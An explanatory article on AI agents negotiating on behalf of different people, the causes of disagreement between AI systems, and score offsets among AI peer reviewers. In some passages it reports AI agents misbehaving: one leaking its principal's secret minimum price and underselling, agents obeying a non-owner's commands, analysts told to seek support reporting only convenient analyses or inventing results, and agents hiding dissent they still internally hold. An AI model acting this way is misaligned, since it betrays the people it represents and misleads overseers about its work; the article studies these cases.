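# AI systems that communicate on behalf of different people, and what happens when they disagree

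## What does it mean for AI systems to communicate on behalf of different people?

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a task over several steps and can send messages or use tools to do so. Most agents now run on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from huge quantities of existing text. Until recently, an agent usually served one person and otherwise dealt only with software, such as files, databases and web pages. Companies now also offer agents that deal with other people. Pine AI sells one that argues over bills and cancels subscriptions by telephone, and Google's "Ask for Me" calls small businesses to ask about prices and availability. When the business also uses an agent to answer, two AI systems are talking, each on behalf of someone affected by the result.

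An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026), a proposed standard for messages between agents, defines the principal as whoever the agent must answer to, whether a single user, a team or a whole company. An agent becomes an intermediary when it speaks for its principal to another principal's agent, as one side's solicitor writes to the other's.

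An intermediary needs a different idea of helpfulness from the usual one of helping whoever is typing. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, show why with the sale of a used car. (Li works for Pine AI, which has an interest in the subject, though the example doesn't depend on that.) A seller tells her agent that she is asking $15,000, that she would accept no less than $12,000, and that the buyer must not learn her minimum or that she is keen to sell. When the buyer asks for the lowest price she would take, the agent answers $12,000. The buyer then makes a final offer of $11,500, and the agent accepts, adding that she seems pretty motivated. By trying to help the buyer, the agent has revealed both things she wanted kept private and sold the car for less than her minimum. An agent that refused to discuss the car at all would avoid these mistakes but could not sell it. *Talk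 is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, a 2026 study of negotiating agents, describes a middle course in which the delegate holds on to its user's preferences, honours commitments and revises shared plans without losing sight of the person it represents.

### Three arrangements that look alike

"AIs talking to each other" can describe situations that have little in common. In one, a single person consults several models, such as a patient who types the same symptoms into ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and compares the answers. The models may contradict one another, but none receives another's answer unless she pastes it in, and she alone decides which to believe.

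A company may instead run a team of agents. Usually, a lead agent splits a task into parts, gives each part to a sub-agent and combines the outputs, for instance by a vote. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) defines the arrangement this way and uses "principal" to mean the lead agent, not a person. The New York start-up CellCog has 13 AI "employees", in roles such as legal and engineering, and one human employee, its founder Nitish Garg, according to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express.

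The agents in such a team can disagree, and a company may add a reviewer agent specifically to find fault with the others' work, but they all serve one owner. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) proposes distinguishing a team from a looser group by whether an agent could keep pursuing its objective when it conflicts with those of the other agents or of the system as a whole. A planner, an executor and a reviewer that jointly produce one piece of software could not, so they are a team. Agents trading in a market could, even if they all have the same instruction to maximise profit, because each pursues its own profit.

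Qian and colleagues define this arrangement by authority. At least two independent principals each have an agent present, and no principal can give orders to another's agent. Intermediaries exist only among agents that answer to different principals. When agents on a team get stuck, the team's owner can decide. Nobody has that power over separate principals, so a settlement requires an agreement between them, a rule they accepted beforehand or an arbiter they both recognise. Escalation, which means stopping the exchange and handing the open question back to the principals, settles the matter in a team but may just put the same question to two people who disagree when the principals are separate. Neither agent can assume that the other is honest or even works properly, so each principal needs an independent way to check afterwards who did what.

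Sharing an employer does not settle which arrangement applies. Qian and colleagues describe two engineers on one software team, Alice and Bob, whose agents edit the same files at the same time, hers to patch a security bug and his to clean up duplicated code. Neither engineer may command the other's agent, although presumably a manager could command both engineers. A similar case arose in practice at the company Every, where staff members have their own agents, called Claws. Every's *Five AI Agents Walk Into a Group Chat* describes how a staff member named Brandon told all the Claws to update their operating rules, and his colleagues' agents complied. He then remarked that this was "kind of a violation". Within minutes, the agents had drafted a procedure under which each would ask its own human before adopting a new rule. Everyone had assumed that the Claws belonged to different people, but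 until that afternoon the Claws had followed instructions from whoever wrote to them.

A single agent can also serve several people at once, as an assistant in a group chat might. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) gives each user a separate utility function, which measures how much that user values each possible outcome. The agent has to arbitrate among the users, which is also hard, but it doesn't have to persuade another agent.

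### Fourteen agents at a dinner

Twenty-two technology founders and investors met for dinner at Motek, a New York restaurant, in September 2026, while 14 of their agents met in an online chatroom. Dorothy Chang, an investor at the venture capital firm Flybridge, had organised both. Her agent, Margot, began by asking each agent to introduce itself, make one request for help and offer help in return. Chang gave the agents 30 minutes, banned them from posting links and let them share only information that their humans had cleared. From what she had seen, she was wary of agents saying inappropriate things, banding together or flooding a site with posts.

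Some agents offered to compare notes on what makes an agent's output useful. Others misread the exercise and asked a question instead of a favour. Garg's agent, Rhea, asked the other agents' humans to let their agents appear on its podcast. One agent challenged the room to name a decision that the agents could take together without a human, and wrote that if nobody could, "we are discussing protocol theater". Infobae's *Mientras 22 empresarios cenaban en Nueva York* (2026) records that the chat led to no operational decisions. None were required, since Chang's rules, as reported, dealt with time and disclosure, and the agents had no question they needed to settle.

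Even so, each principal at the dinner had their own agent, and there was a limit on what each agent could reveal. Chang read parts of the chat aloud at the table, and the guests mostly agreed with the positions their agents had taken. She compared the agents to publicists or talent agents, saying "They are advocating on our behalf". It is harder to judge how closely an agent's positions match its principal's when the principal isn't there to hear parts of the conversation.

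### From labelled messages to plain language

Software agents were exchanging messages long before language models existed. Botti (2025) recounts in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* that the research agency of the US Department of Defense started a programme around 1990 to let software from different developers share knowledge. The programme produced KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language. Its designers drew on the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle, who had argued that people act by speaking, as when they ask, inform or promise. Each KQML message therefore states its purpose in a label separate from its content, so that the receiving program can tell a question from an assertion before processing either. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) began issuing standards in 1996 and defined the labels more precisely in a language called FIPA-ACL. By the late 2000s,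 a European research programme was studying software that negotiates on people's behalf, which is why Botti suspects that today's enthusiasts are redoing earlier work.

IBM's *What is AI agent communication?* still calls KQML and FIPA-ACL the dominant protocols, but the survey it cites dates from March 1999. Agents that run on language models often write to each other in ordinary prose, which can express anything but lacks the labels those protocols use to mark a message's purpose. The receiving model has to infer whether "We could say that the drug helps" is a proposal, a concession or a finding.

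Current protocols, which are agreed formats and rules for messages, mostly govern how a message travels and leave its wording free. One of them, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), connects an agent to tools and data. Anthropic gave it in 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, a neutral body under the Linux Foundation. When a new specification came out on 28 July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million. These figures don't measure how many conversations use the protocol. The project has since published a new roadmap but no newer specification.

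Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that connects AI agents to each other. Google released it in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation that June, and IBM merged a rival protocol into it in August. The first stable version followed in March 2026. *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (Linux Foundation, 2026) reports that more than 150 organizations support the protocol. In August 2026, the project joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation.

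*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, describes four parts of an exchange over A2A. An agent publishes a card that describes its abilities and how to reach it. Another agent reads the card and opens a task, the unit of work, which has a number and a state such as "working" or "completed". The two agents send each other messages about the task, and any output is called an artifact. Neither agent sees the other's tools, memory, model or plan.

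The list of supporters does not show how much of this traffic runs between separate principals. A prominent use in the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) is Huawei's phone assistant handing jobs to agents inside apps, which is closer to delegation than negotiation. Qian and colleagues go further and argue that A2A assumes a single principal throughout. That seems too strong, since Google Cloud and PayPal are using it to let shopping agents deal with merchants' agents. Still, on Qian and colleagues' reading, A2A has no provision for two equals who cannot agree.

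### Two laboratories and one statement

Suppose two laboratories, North and South, have each tested whether the same drug prevents relapse in patients who have recovered from an illness. In North's trial, 20 of 100 patients on the drug relapsed, compared with 35 of 100 on a placebo. In South's trial, 28 of 100 relapsed on the drug and 30 of 100 on a placebo. A health agency wants one joint statement on whether the drug reduces relapse. Each laboratory has left the drafting to its AI assistant, which has seen only that laboratory's data. This resembles a case that Qian and colleagues consider, in which lawyers' agents from two sides draft one contract and neither side may overwrite the other's text.

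North's head of research starts by telling her assistant to agree a text with South's assistant. She gives it the trial data, but says that no patient records may leave the laboratory and that it must not mention her unpublished follow-up study. This briefing is private context. In Li and Shi's description of the set-up, an agent has one channel with its principal and a separate one with the other side, and the other side never sees the principal's channel. That channel stays open throughout, so she can ask for news or change her instructions.

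The assistant now looks up the trial results, perhaps through MCP, and drafts a message. It writes that North's data show the drug reduces relapse, and that the statement should open with that finding. The head of research's best chance to step in is before the message is sent, when she can still correct it without South knowing. She won't get that chance if the laboratory has let the assistant send messages on its own. Under the July specification of MCP, a tool can pause during a job and ask the user to confirm, so the laboratory could instead have the messaging tool wait for her approval.

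South receives only the text of the message and any attached file. South's assistant reads the sentence about reduced relapse alongside its own briefing and a trial in which 28 and 30 patients relapsed. It can't see North's figures of 20 and 35 unless North's assistant sends them. If it asks for them, North's assistant must decide whether its instructions allow it to answer or whether to check with the head of research first. A2A has an "input required" state, which pauses the task until the missing information arrives. Either a person or the other agent can supply that information, so a pause doesn't guarantee that a human will look at the request.

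South's assistant replies that its data do not support the sentence, and that it could accept "may reduce relapse in some patients". Someone at South may have approved this wording, or nobody may have read it. A2A hides each side's inner workings, so North's assistant cannot tell which from the protocol alone.

Each assistant then reports to its own principal. North's head of research hears that South accepts a benefit in some patients and that only the wording remains open. Her counterpart at South hears that North claims an effect his trial did not find, and that his own assistant has offered a cautious compromise. Both reports are defensible summaries of the same two messages. To compare them with what the assistants wrote, either principal would have to open the exchange record, which contains the stored messages and the sources and tool results behind them. Each laboratory holds only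 its own part of that record. No one has yet put the 400 patients in one table, and the agency still has no statement.

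## Why do two AI systems disagree?

North's assistant wrote that the drug reduces relapse, and South's assistant replied that South's data do not support that claim. More data might resolve the disagreement, but they might not help if the laboratories actually disagree about credit or about what "reduces relapse" means.

### Facts, interests and words

Two agents have a factual disagreement when they give different answers to a question that has a right answer. For example, there is a right answer to whether the drug lowers the relapse rate by at least ten percentage points in patients like these, even if 400 patients are too few to determine it with confidence.

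Two AI systems have a conflict of interest when they disagree because their principals want incompatible outcomes. North's assistant also asked for the joint statement to open with North's finding, and South might prefer to open with its own. The laboratories could accept every figure in both trials and still argue about this. One check for a conflict of interest is to ask whether either side would still object to the text if both accepted the same figures. The check is imperfect because a laboratory that hopes to sell the drug has a reason to keep disputing the figures.

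In a verbal disagreement, two agents seem to differ only because they use words or measures differently. In North's trial, relapses fell from 35 in 100 to 20 in 100. One agent may report this result as a drop of 15 percentage points and another as a drop of 43 per cent. A third might report the same result as an odds ratio of 0.46, which is the odds of relapse on the drug (20 to 80) divided by the odds on the placebo (35 to 65). In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI systems analyse the same data thousands of times. They told every AI analyst in advance which quantity to estimate, so that two analysts would not appear to disagree because one computed an odds ratio and the other a difference in risk. Agents can take a similar precaution by converting both claims to the same measure before they argue.

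Two systems can also agree on wording but disagree about what it means. *How to Model AI Agents as Personas?* (2026), which reports simulated conversations between types of agent found on the social network Moltbook, warns that agents can settle on the same stated position for incompatible reasons. This could happen with South's compromise, "may reduce relapse in some patients". North could take it to mean that an identifiable group of patients benefits, while South could mean only that nobody has ruled out a benefit. Asking each side what result would make the sentence false would reveal the difference.

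### Random variation

Chance is the easiest cause of disagreement to check for. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that the program then picks a token at random, weighted by these probabilities, and that a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the program should always pick the most probable token, but in practice the output still varies slightly. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, attributes this remaining variation to the few places where two options are almost equally probable. When a model reasons at length before answering, a small early difference can lead to larger ones later.

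*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) tested whether two small, older models gave the same output when identical prompts were repeated at temperature zero. GPT-4o mini gave distinct outputs in about 24 per cent of runs and Llama 3.1 8B in about 9 per cent. Small changes to the prompt raised these figures to 57 and 27 per cent.

Runs that produce different text can still give the same answer. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote between 6 and 11 versions of the code in each experiment, and all of them were correct. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 succeeded about 96 per cent of the time in each of three runs. Results seem less consistent in data analysis. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that two runs with the same data and settings could produce different conclusions,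 although it covered only one task and gave the models no chance to revise their code.

To detect random variation, each laboratory can ask its own assistant the question ten times. If North's assistant calls the drug effective in six runs and South's does so in five, a single disagreement between them is very weak evidence of a real difference. If the counts are ten and zero, something other than random variation is causing the disagreement.

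### Different information

Even when an assistant gives a consistent answer from run to run, that answer may depend on what it has read. In *Writing literature reviews with AI*, Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026) had Claude review research on how food systems become more sustainable. They gave it two selections from 280 papers: the 31 that Claude had rated most relevant and the 31 that two of the researchers preferred. With the same prompt, Claude wrote a mainstream, politically neutral review from its own selection and a critical review that addressed power from the researchers' selection, which included more work from outside the dominant Western research community. Nobody had asked for either slant. The team compared only one review from each selection, so chance may explain part of the contrast, but each review's slant matches the papers it was based on.

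Two assistants may disagree because they have different information. Whoever is testing for this can give both the same documents and change nothing else. If their answers converge once each has both trials, they differed because of information. The tester could also ask each assistant for a figure from every document to check that it used them all, because Claude left 11 of the researchers' chosen papers out of its review.

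North's head of research does not allow patient records to leave the laboratory, but the test may need only the number of patients and relapses in each group.

### Different instructions

Bertran and colleagues varied the instructions they gave AI analysts but kept the data, the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate the same. Their three data sets covered football referees and players' skin colour, AI assistance and programming speed, and television news and political views. They told some analysts that the hypothesis was implausible and others that it was plausible, and encouraged some to keep trying analyses until one supported it. Another AI system audited all 4,946 runs and rejected a third of them for faults such as invented results.

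The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical and the most eager instructions, depending on the data set. Telling an analyst that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. Telling it to look for support changed the results much more. I guess most readers will agree that an assistant briefed to get North's finding to the top of a statement is closer to an analyst told to look for support than to a neutral one.

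*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) examines how AI agents' instructions affect their results. Agents assigned opposing views on immigration tried increasingly different analyses of the same data, then tended to report the ones that supported their view. Two of them got nearly the same negative estimate but interpreted it differently. The anti-immigration agent took it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to other differences between countries and called for further adjustment.

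Swapping the assistants' instructions would show whether the instructions caused the disagreement. If North's assistant gives the same answer as South's when it has South's instructions and its original data, the instructions explain the difference. A list of every analysis each assistant ran, including those it left out of its report, would show whether it had picked the convenient ones.

### Different training

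Two models can still disagree when given the same documents and instructions, because their developers trained them differently. Bertran and colleagues tested this by changing the model and keeping everything else fixed. The four models differed substantially on the referees and the programmers, but only slightly on television news.

The ratings behind the food review show how far people and models can differ in judgment. Annabelle Gouttebroze and Julian Madera, two of the researchers, each gave all 280 papers one to three stars for relevance, and so did ChatGPT and Claude. The team compared the ratings using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

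κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each mark. If two raters agree on 60 per cent of papers when chance would give 42 per cent, kappa is 0.18 divided by 0.58, or 0.31. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

| Raters | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Gouttebroze and Madera | 0.310 |
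| Gouttebroze and ChatGPT | −0.008 |
| Madera and Claude | 0.172 |

The two people agreed only moderately, and ChatGPT agreed with Gouttebroze no more than chance would predict. Lahlou and colleagues report agreement for only two of the four person-model pairs, and not between the two models. The models' ratings also varied less than the people's. The researchers' 31 preferred papers and Claude's 31 had six in common, while two random selections of that size would share three or four.

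Training can't fully explain this. Gouttebroze and Madera worked on the same project and had discussed what makes a good paper, so they shared background that the models lacked. For papers that looked irrelevant, they read no more than the abstract and an AI-written summary. AI reviewers of scientific papers also differ from one another (see the next section).

In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) isolated one part of training, the random numbers it starts from. Their "scientists" were small neural networks, not language models, and never exchanged messages. Each network received simulated positions and velocities of moving objects and learned to predict how the velocities would change. It learned a separate function of position and velocity for each physical system, such as a pendulum, and a single rule for turning all of these functions into predictions. The rule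 could draw on 172 possible terms.

Physicists have two standard functions for this. The Hamiltonian adds kinetic energy, the energy of movement, to potential energy, the energy stored by position. The Lagrangian subtracts potential energy from kinetic energy. Fu and colleagues classified each network by whether its function resembled a sum or a difference. When the networks had to model only a mass on a spring or a pendulum, more than 90 per cent learned something like the Hamiltonian. Once the researchers added orbits under gravity, a spring obeying relativity and two invented systems, the networks shifted towards the Lagrangian.

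Fu and colleagues conclude that two AI scientists do agree, with caveats. One caveat is that their data used coordinates in which the Lagrangian works directly and the Hamiltonian often doesn't, so they do not find the shift toward the Lagrangian very surprising. The networks' starting values also mattered. Some networks that handled a simple system failed on a harder one, and the share that had succeeded at every stage fell as the number of systems grew.

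For a plain spring, both functions can yield the same motion, so deciding between two networks that had learned different ones would require measurements of a harder system. Similarly, when two language models explain a result differently, one can decide between them by looking for a new case where their explanations predict different outcomes.

### Aumann's theorem

Under certain conditions, differences in information cannot sustain a disagreement. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that two people with the same prior must have equal posteriors for an event if those posteriors are common knowledge. A prior is someone's set of probabilities before seeing any private information, and a posterior is the probability after seeing it. The theorem assumes that both people update by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence. Common knowledge means that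 each knows the other's posterior, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose that North's posterior for "the drug works" is 0.80, that South's is 0.25 and that both are common knowledge. List every situation consistent with what is common knowledge. North's private data divide this list into groups of situations that North cannot tell apart. North's posterior must be 0.80 in every group, because that value is common knowledge. The probability that the drug works, given the whole list, is a weighted average of the probabilities in these groups, so it is also 0.80. South's data divide the same list into different groups, and South's posterior is 0.25 in each, so the same reasoning gives a probability of 0.25 for the whole list. But with a common prior, there can be only one probability for the whole list, so the two posteriors can't both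 have been common knowledge.

The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, quoted by Econlib, say that knowing someone's opinion gives you a powerful summary of everything that person knows. If South learns that North's estimate is 0.80, South can infer that North has seen something favourable and should adjust its own estimate.

*TRACE* (2026), a proposal for auditing agents' decisions, points out that systems that repeatedly and honestly exchange posterior probabilities will converge whether or not the claim they are assessing is true. Agreement also doesn't mean that they have shared all the relevant information. Suppose that North sees one tossed coin, South sees another, and the question is whether the coins match. Each gives a probability of 0.50, so they agree immediately. Exchanging more probabilities will teach them nothing, although either could settle the question by telling the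 other "heads" or "tails".

### Pooling the two trials

If the laboratories combine their evidence, they can do better than just agree. Suppose the drug either works, meaning it cuts relapse by a worthwhile amount, or does nothing. Suppose also that North's results are four times as probable if the drug works as if it does nothing, and South's are only a third as probable. These likelihood ratios, 4 and 1/3, were chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. To calculate real ones from the trials, a statistician would first have to decide how large a worthwhile effect is.

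Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio. If both assistants start with even odds, North's reaches odds of 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80, and South's reaches odds of 1 to 3, a probability of 0.25. To use both trials, multiply both ratios:

1 × 4 × 1/3 = 4/3

Odds of 4 to 3 are a probability of 4/7, or about 0.57. Calculating these odds requires the two sets of data to be independent given the hypothesis, meaning that once you know whether the drug works, knowing one trial's result doesn't help you predict the other's.

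Averaging the two reports gives 0.525, which is close to the pooled probability in this case. But averaging doesn't account for the fact that two independent trials in favour are stronger evidence than one. If South's trial had also had a likelihood ratio of 4, both assistants would report 0.80 and so would the average, while the pooled odds would be 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94.

Multiplying also gives the wrong answer if the evidence overlaps. If both laboratories had analysed the same patients, the right answer would be 0.80, and multiplying to get 0.94 would count those patients twice. The two reports of 0.80 would look the same whether or not the patients were the same, so agents should exchange their evidence as well as their verdicts.

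With the actual counts, the assistants can combine the laboratories' results in a table that nobody had made. It shows relapses in 48 of 200 patients on the drug (24 per cent) and 65 of 200 on the placebo (32.5 per cent). In a standard test, this difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, although the difference in North's trial alone passes it. Adding the counts together makes sense only if the laboratories gave similar patients the same dose, so the assistants would also have to share details of the patients and doses.

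### Do language models meet the conditions?

Konigsberg's *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?* explains why agents built on language models seem to fit the assumptions of Aumann's theorem unusually well. Two copies of one model have the same weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that determine its output), which looks like a common prior. Even models from different companies learn from much of the same text. When agents debate, each usually receives the other's answers in full, which looks like common knowledge.

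He then argues that the resemblance fails. Training on the same text does not give models the same prior, because differences in design, starting numbers and later adjustments lead to different weights. Models also don't follow Bayes' rule, since rewording a question can produce a contradictory answer. His main objection is that the models have no beliefs. A model may write "The probability of rain tomorrow is 70%" because those words are a likely continuation of the text, without having assigned rain a probability of 0.7. He therefore calls a clash between two models "pseudo-disagreement" and says that it provides evidence only about the models, not about the world.

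He is surely right that when one model runs twice on the same prompt, neither run has seen anything the other hasn't. Even then, as he accepts, widely scattered answers can suggest that a question is hard or unclear. But his claim that these agents have no private information doesn't apply to intermediaries. North's assistant has read a trial that South's has not, and their answers differ at least partly because 200 patients in one trial fared differently from 200 in another.

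The argument from belief is also weaker than it looks. When a critic objects that models contain internal signals that track the truth, Konigsberg replies that a thermometer tracks temperature without believing that it is cold. But people consult thermometers because they track temperature. If two thermometers differ, at least one is wrong, and the one with the better record deserves more trust. Similarly, a model that gives claims a probability of 0.80 should be judged by whether about 80 per cent of those claims turn out true, a property called calibration.

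Konigsberg has stronger grounds for doubting that a model's words reflect its internal state. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined agents that gave in to a unanimous majority and found that some still internally represented the premise they had stopped stating. An agent can therefore read everything another agent writes without knowing its posterior. So Aumann's theorem doesn't guarantee that two such agents will converge, but their disagreement can still be informative.

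How much evidence one AI system conveys to another depends on what its message includes. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, use a simple model to show how evidence is lost when only verdicts are shared. In one case, Alice's first clue raises the probability of "yes" from 0.50 to 0.70. Bob's clue lowers it to 0.55, so he still answers "yes". Alice has a second clue, but she can interpret it only if she knows Bob's clue, which his "yes" doesn't reveal. If he had told her 0.55, she could have worked out his clue, and her second clue would have lowered the probability to 0.45, making the answer "no". With these numbers, exchanging verdicts leads to the wrong choice a quarter of the time.

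Real models benefit less from stating probabilities. Shi and colleagues gave two agents complementary halves of a maze and had them choose each move together. For three of the four models tested, stating probabilities worked no better than naming a move. The researchers then trained a small program on 100 solved mazes to correct the probabilities before the other agent saw them. After four rounds of messages, the success rate was at least double the rate with uncorrected probabilities. Some of that gain came from a simple pattern in these mazes, where the right move was down or right 97 per cent of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a rule against the other moves did about as well as the correction. Two laboratories drafting a single statement would have no solved cases on which to train such a correction.

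The agents did worst when each received the other's full response, including its reasoning. The two models tested this way solved almost no mazes, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85 per cent when it saw the whole maze. Mazes are very different from drug trials, but the result suggests that North's assistant should send South's its patient counts, the dose and how it chose the patients, in a form that South's can check, and leave out lengthy arguments.

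## How far do AI reviewers of scientific papers disagree?

In peer review, researchers read a paper that other researchers have submitted to a journal or conference, list its faults and usually give it a score. Here, one person's AI system already reads text that another person's AI system wrote. Pangram, an AI-detection company, classed 21 per cent of the 75,800 reviews at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, as entirely AI-generated (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*).

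North's and South's assistants could reply to each other. In peer review, each AI system reads the paper and responds with a review, so the evidence mostly concerns how far the systems disagree before any discussion. Researchers who compare AI reviewers usually give them all the same paper and instructions, so any disagreement comes from differences in training or from chance.

### Three AI reviewers at Agents4Science

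AI systems openly served as both authors and reviewers at Agents4Science, an online conference held on 22 October 2025. Its organisers, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), describe the results in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*. Every paper had to have an AI system as its main author, but humans could be co-authors. For 57 per cent of submissions, the human co-authors estimated that AI had done at least half the work at every stage, from forming the hypothesis to writing the text.

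The organisers received 315 submissions and rejected 62 because they were incomplete. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then each scored the remaining 253 papers from 1 to 6, following the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. Seventy-nine papers averaged at least 4.0, and each went on to a human expert who scored it without seeing the AI reviews. The organisers accepted 48 of them.

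| Reviewer | Mean score (253 papers) | Mean distance from the human score (79 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

Suppose a paper received the average score from each model, which was 4.23 for Gemini, 3.0 for Claude and 2.30 for GPT-5. Only Gemini's score is above the cut-off of 4.0, so a conference with a single AI reviewer would have passed the paper if it used Gemini and failed it if it used Claude or GPT-5. Agents4Science applied the cut-off to the average of all three scores, which is 3.18 here, so the paper would have failed. Even the maximum score of 6 from Gemini would not have changed this, because the paper would have needed 6.7 to bring the average up to 4.0.

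The experts scored only 79 papers, all of which the AI reviewers had scored highly. This selection probably makes the models look more generous than they would on a random sample. Even so, Gemini's distance from the human scores is large. If its scores were the higher ones, as its overall average suggests, the experts gave these papers no more than about 3.3 on average and would have rejected many of them at the same cut-off. Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that the experiments were unfinished or that the authors had picked only the favourable results.

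Before the conference, Bianchi and colleagues had used older ICLR papers to adjust the AI reviewers' instructions so that the AI scores correlated as strongly as possible with human scores. But tuning for correlation could not have closed the gap between Gemini's and GPT-5's scores. At the conference, the average correlation between two models' scores was 0.48.

### Why correlation hides an offset

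The usual measure, Pearson's correlation, compares how far each score lies from that reviewer's own average:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here x and y are the two reviewers' scores for a paper, and x̄ and ȳ are their average scores over all papers. Because the formula subtracts each reviewer's average, a reviewer could add two points to every score without changing r. For example, if one reviewer gives three papers 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 4, 5 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1. Yet with a cut-off of 4.0, the first reviewer would reject all three papers and the second would accept them all.

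A constant gap like this, called an offset, resembles a verbal disagreement because the two reviewers use the same scale differently. Subtracting each model's average score removes the offset. The models at Agents4Science would still have disagreed about which papers were better, because a correlation of 0.48 means one model's scores account for only about 23 per cent (0.48 squared) of the variation in another's.

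A consistent offset between AI reviewers' scores does little harm when every paper has the same reviewers, as at Agents4Science, because it moves all the averages equally. It is a bigger problem at a conference like ICLR, where one paper might get a generous AI reviewer and the next a harsh one.

Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, show that instructions can easily change the offset between a model's scores and human reviewers' scores. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 score 7,083 papers from ICLR 2024 under ten sets of instructions. Given only the paper and the review form, the model scored papers an average of 1.46 points higher than human reviewers did, on a scale from 1 to 10. The offset fell to 0.20 under a longer set of instructions, which included being selective and choosing the lower score when undecided. The rank correlation, which measures how closely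 two reviewers agree on the order of papers, rose only from 0.377 to 0.387.

Another version had the model lower its first score by about a point in most cases. This nearly eliminated the offset, but the rank correlation fell to 0.321. Organisers can therefore get almost any average score they want from an AI reviewer without making it better at identifying which papers human reviewers prefer.

A single correction doesn't work for every kind of paper either. Qin and colleagues also tested GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and adjusted each model's scores to have the same average and spread as the human scores. All four models still scored papers on learning theory lower than humans did. They also scored papers with long titles higher relative to human reviewers. The AI score minus the human score was 0.74 to 0.91 points higher for the third of papers with the longest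 titles than for the third with the shortest, after adjustment for many other features of the papers. It isn't clear whether the titles themselves caused this or something else about those papers did.

Newer models also differ in how high they tend to score. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) compared GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 on 300 papers from ICLR 2026. A third of the papers had been rejected, a third accepted as posters, and a third chosen for talks, which few papers get. The models scored them from 0 to 10 in steps of two, with 6 meaning slightly above the acceptance threshold. The median rejected paper got 4 from GPT-5.4, Claude and the human reviewers, but 6 from Gemini. Gemini gave 16 of the rejected papers an 8.

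All three models scored accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none gave papers accepted as talks a higher median score than those accepted as posters. GPT-5.4 and Claude gave both groups a median of 6, and Gemini gave both 8. The human medians were 5.33 for posters and 6.5 for talks. Because the human scores helped decide which papers became talks, this difference doesn't prove that the models can't recognise excellent work.

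Which company's model scores papers more harshly varies between studies. At Agents4Science, GPT-5 gave lower scores than Claude Sonnet 4. But when Baumann and colleagues used almost the same instructions on 60 papers from ICLR 2026, GPT-5.1 averaged 7.3 out of 10 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 6.1, compared with 4.3 for the human reviewers. Anyone who wants to correct for a model's harshness or leniency would have to measure it again for each new model and probably for each new collection of papers.

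### Reviews that resemble each other

Baumann and colleagues worry that AI reviewers agree too much. They measured agreement by converting each review into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning and wording, then calculating how similar the lists were. The highest possible similarity is 1. For the 60 papers, GPT-5.1's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882, compared with 0.811 for the human reviews.

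The fixed layout that the AI reviewers had to follow could explain some of this similarity, but the gap between AI and human reviews grew when Baumann and colleagues compared only the weaknesses and questions in each review. The similarity scores were then 0.835 for the AI reviews and 0.658 for the human ones. The models also reused stock phrases. Claude's reviews of 22 per cent of the papers included the phrase "how does the method handle".

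The effect looks much weaker in the reviews that people submitted to ICLR. Baumann and colleagues compared reviews of different papers and found an average similarity of 0.486 for the fully AI-generated reviews and 0.467 for the rest. Among reviews of similar length, the figures were 0.480 and 0.471. The most common phrase in the AI-generated reviews appeared in only 0.8 per cent of them, compared with 0.5 per cent for the other reviews. Presumably, reviewers at ICLR used a range of models and instructions, while the simulation used two models and one set of instructions. If a conference ran its own AI reviewers, their reviews would be more like those in the simulation.

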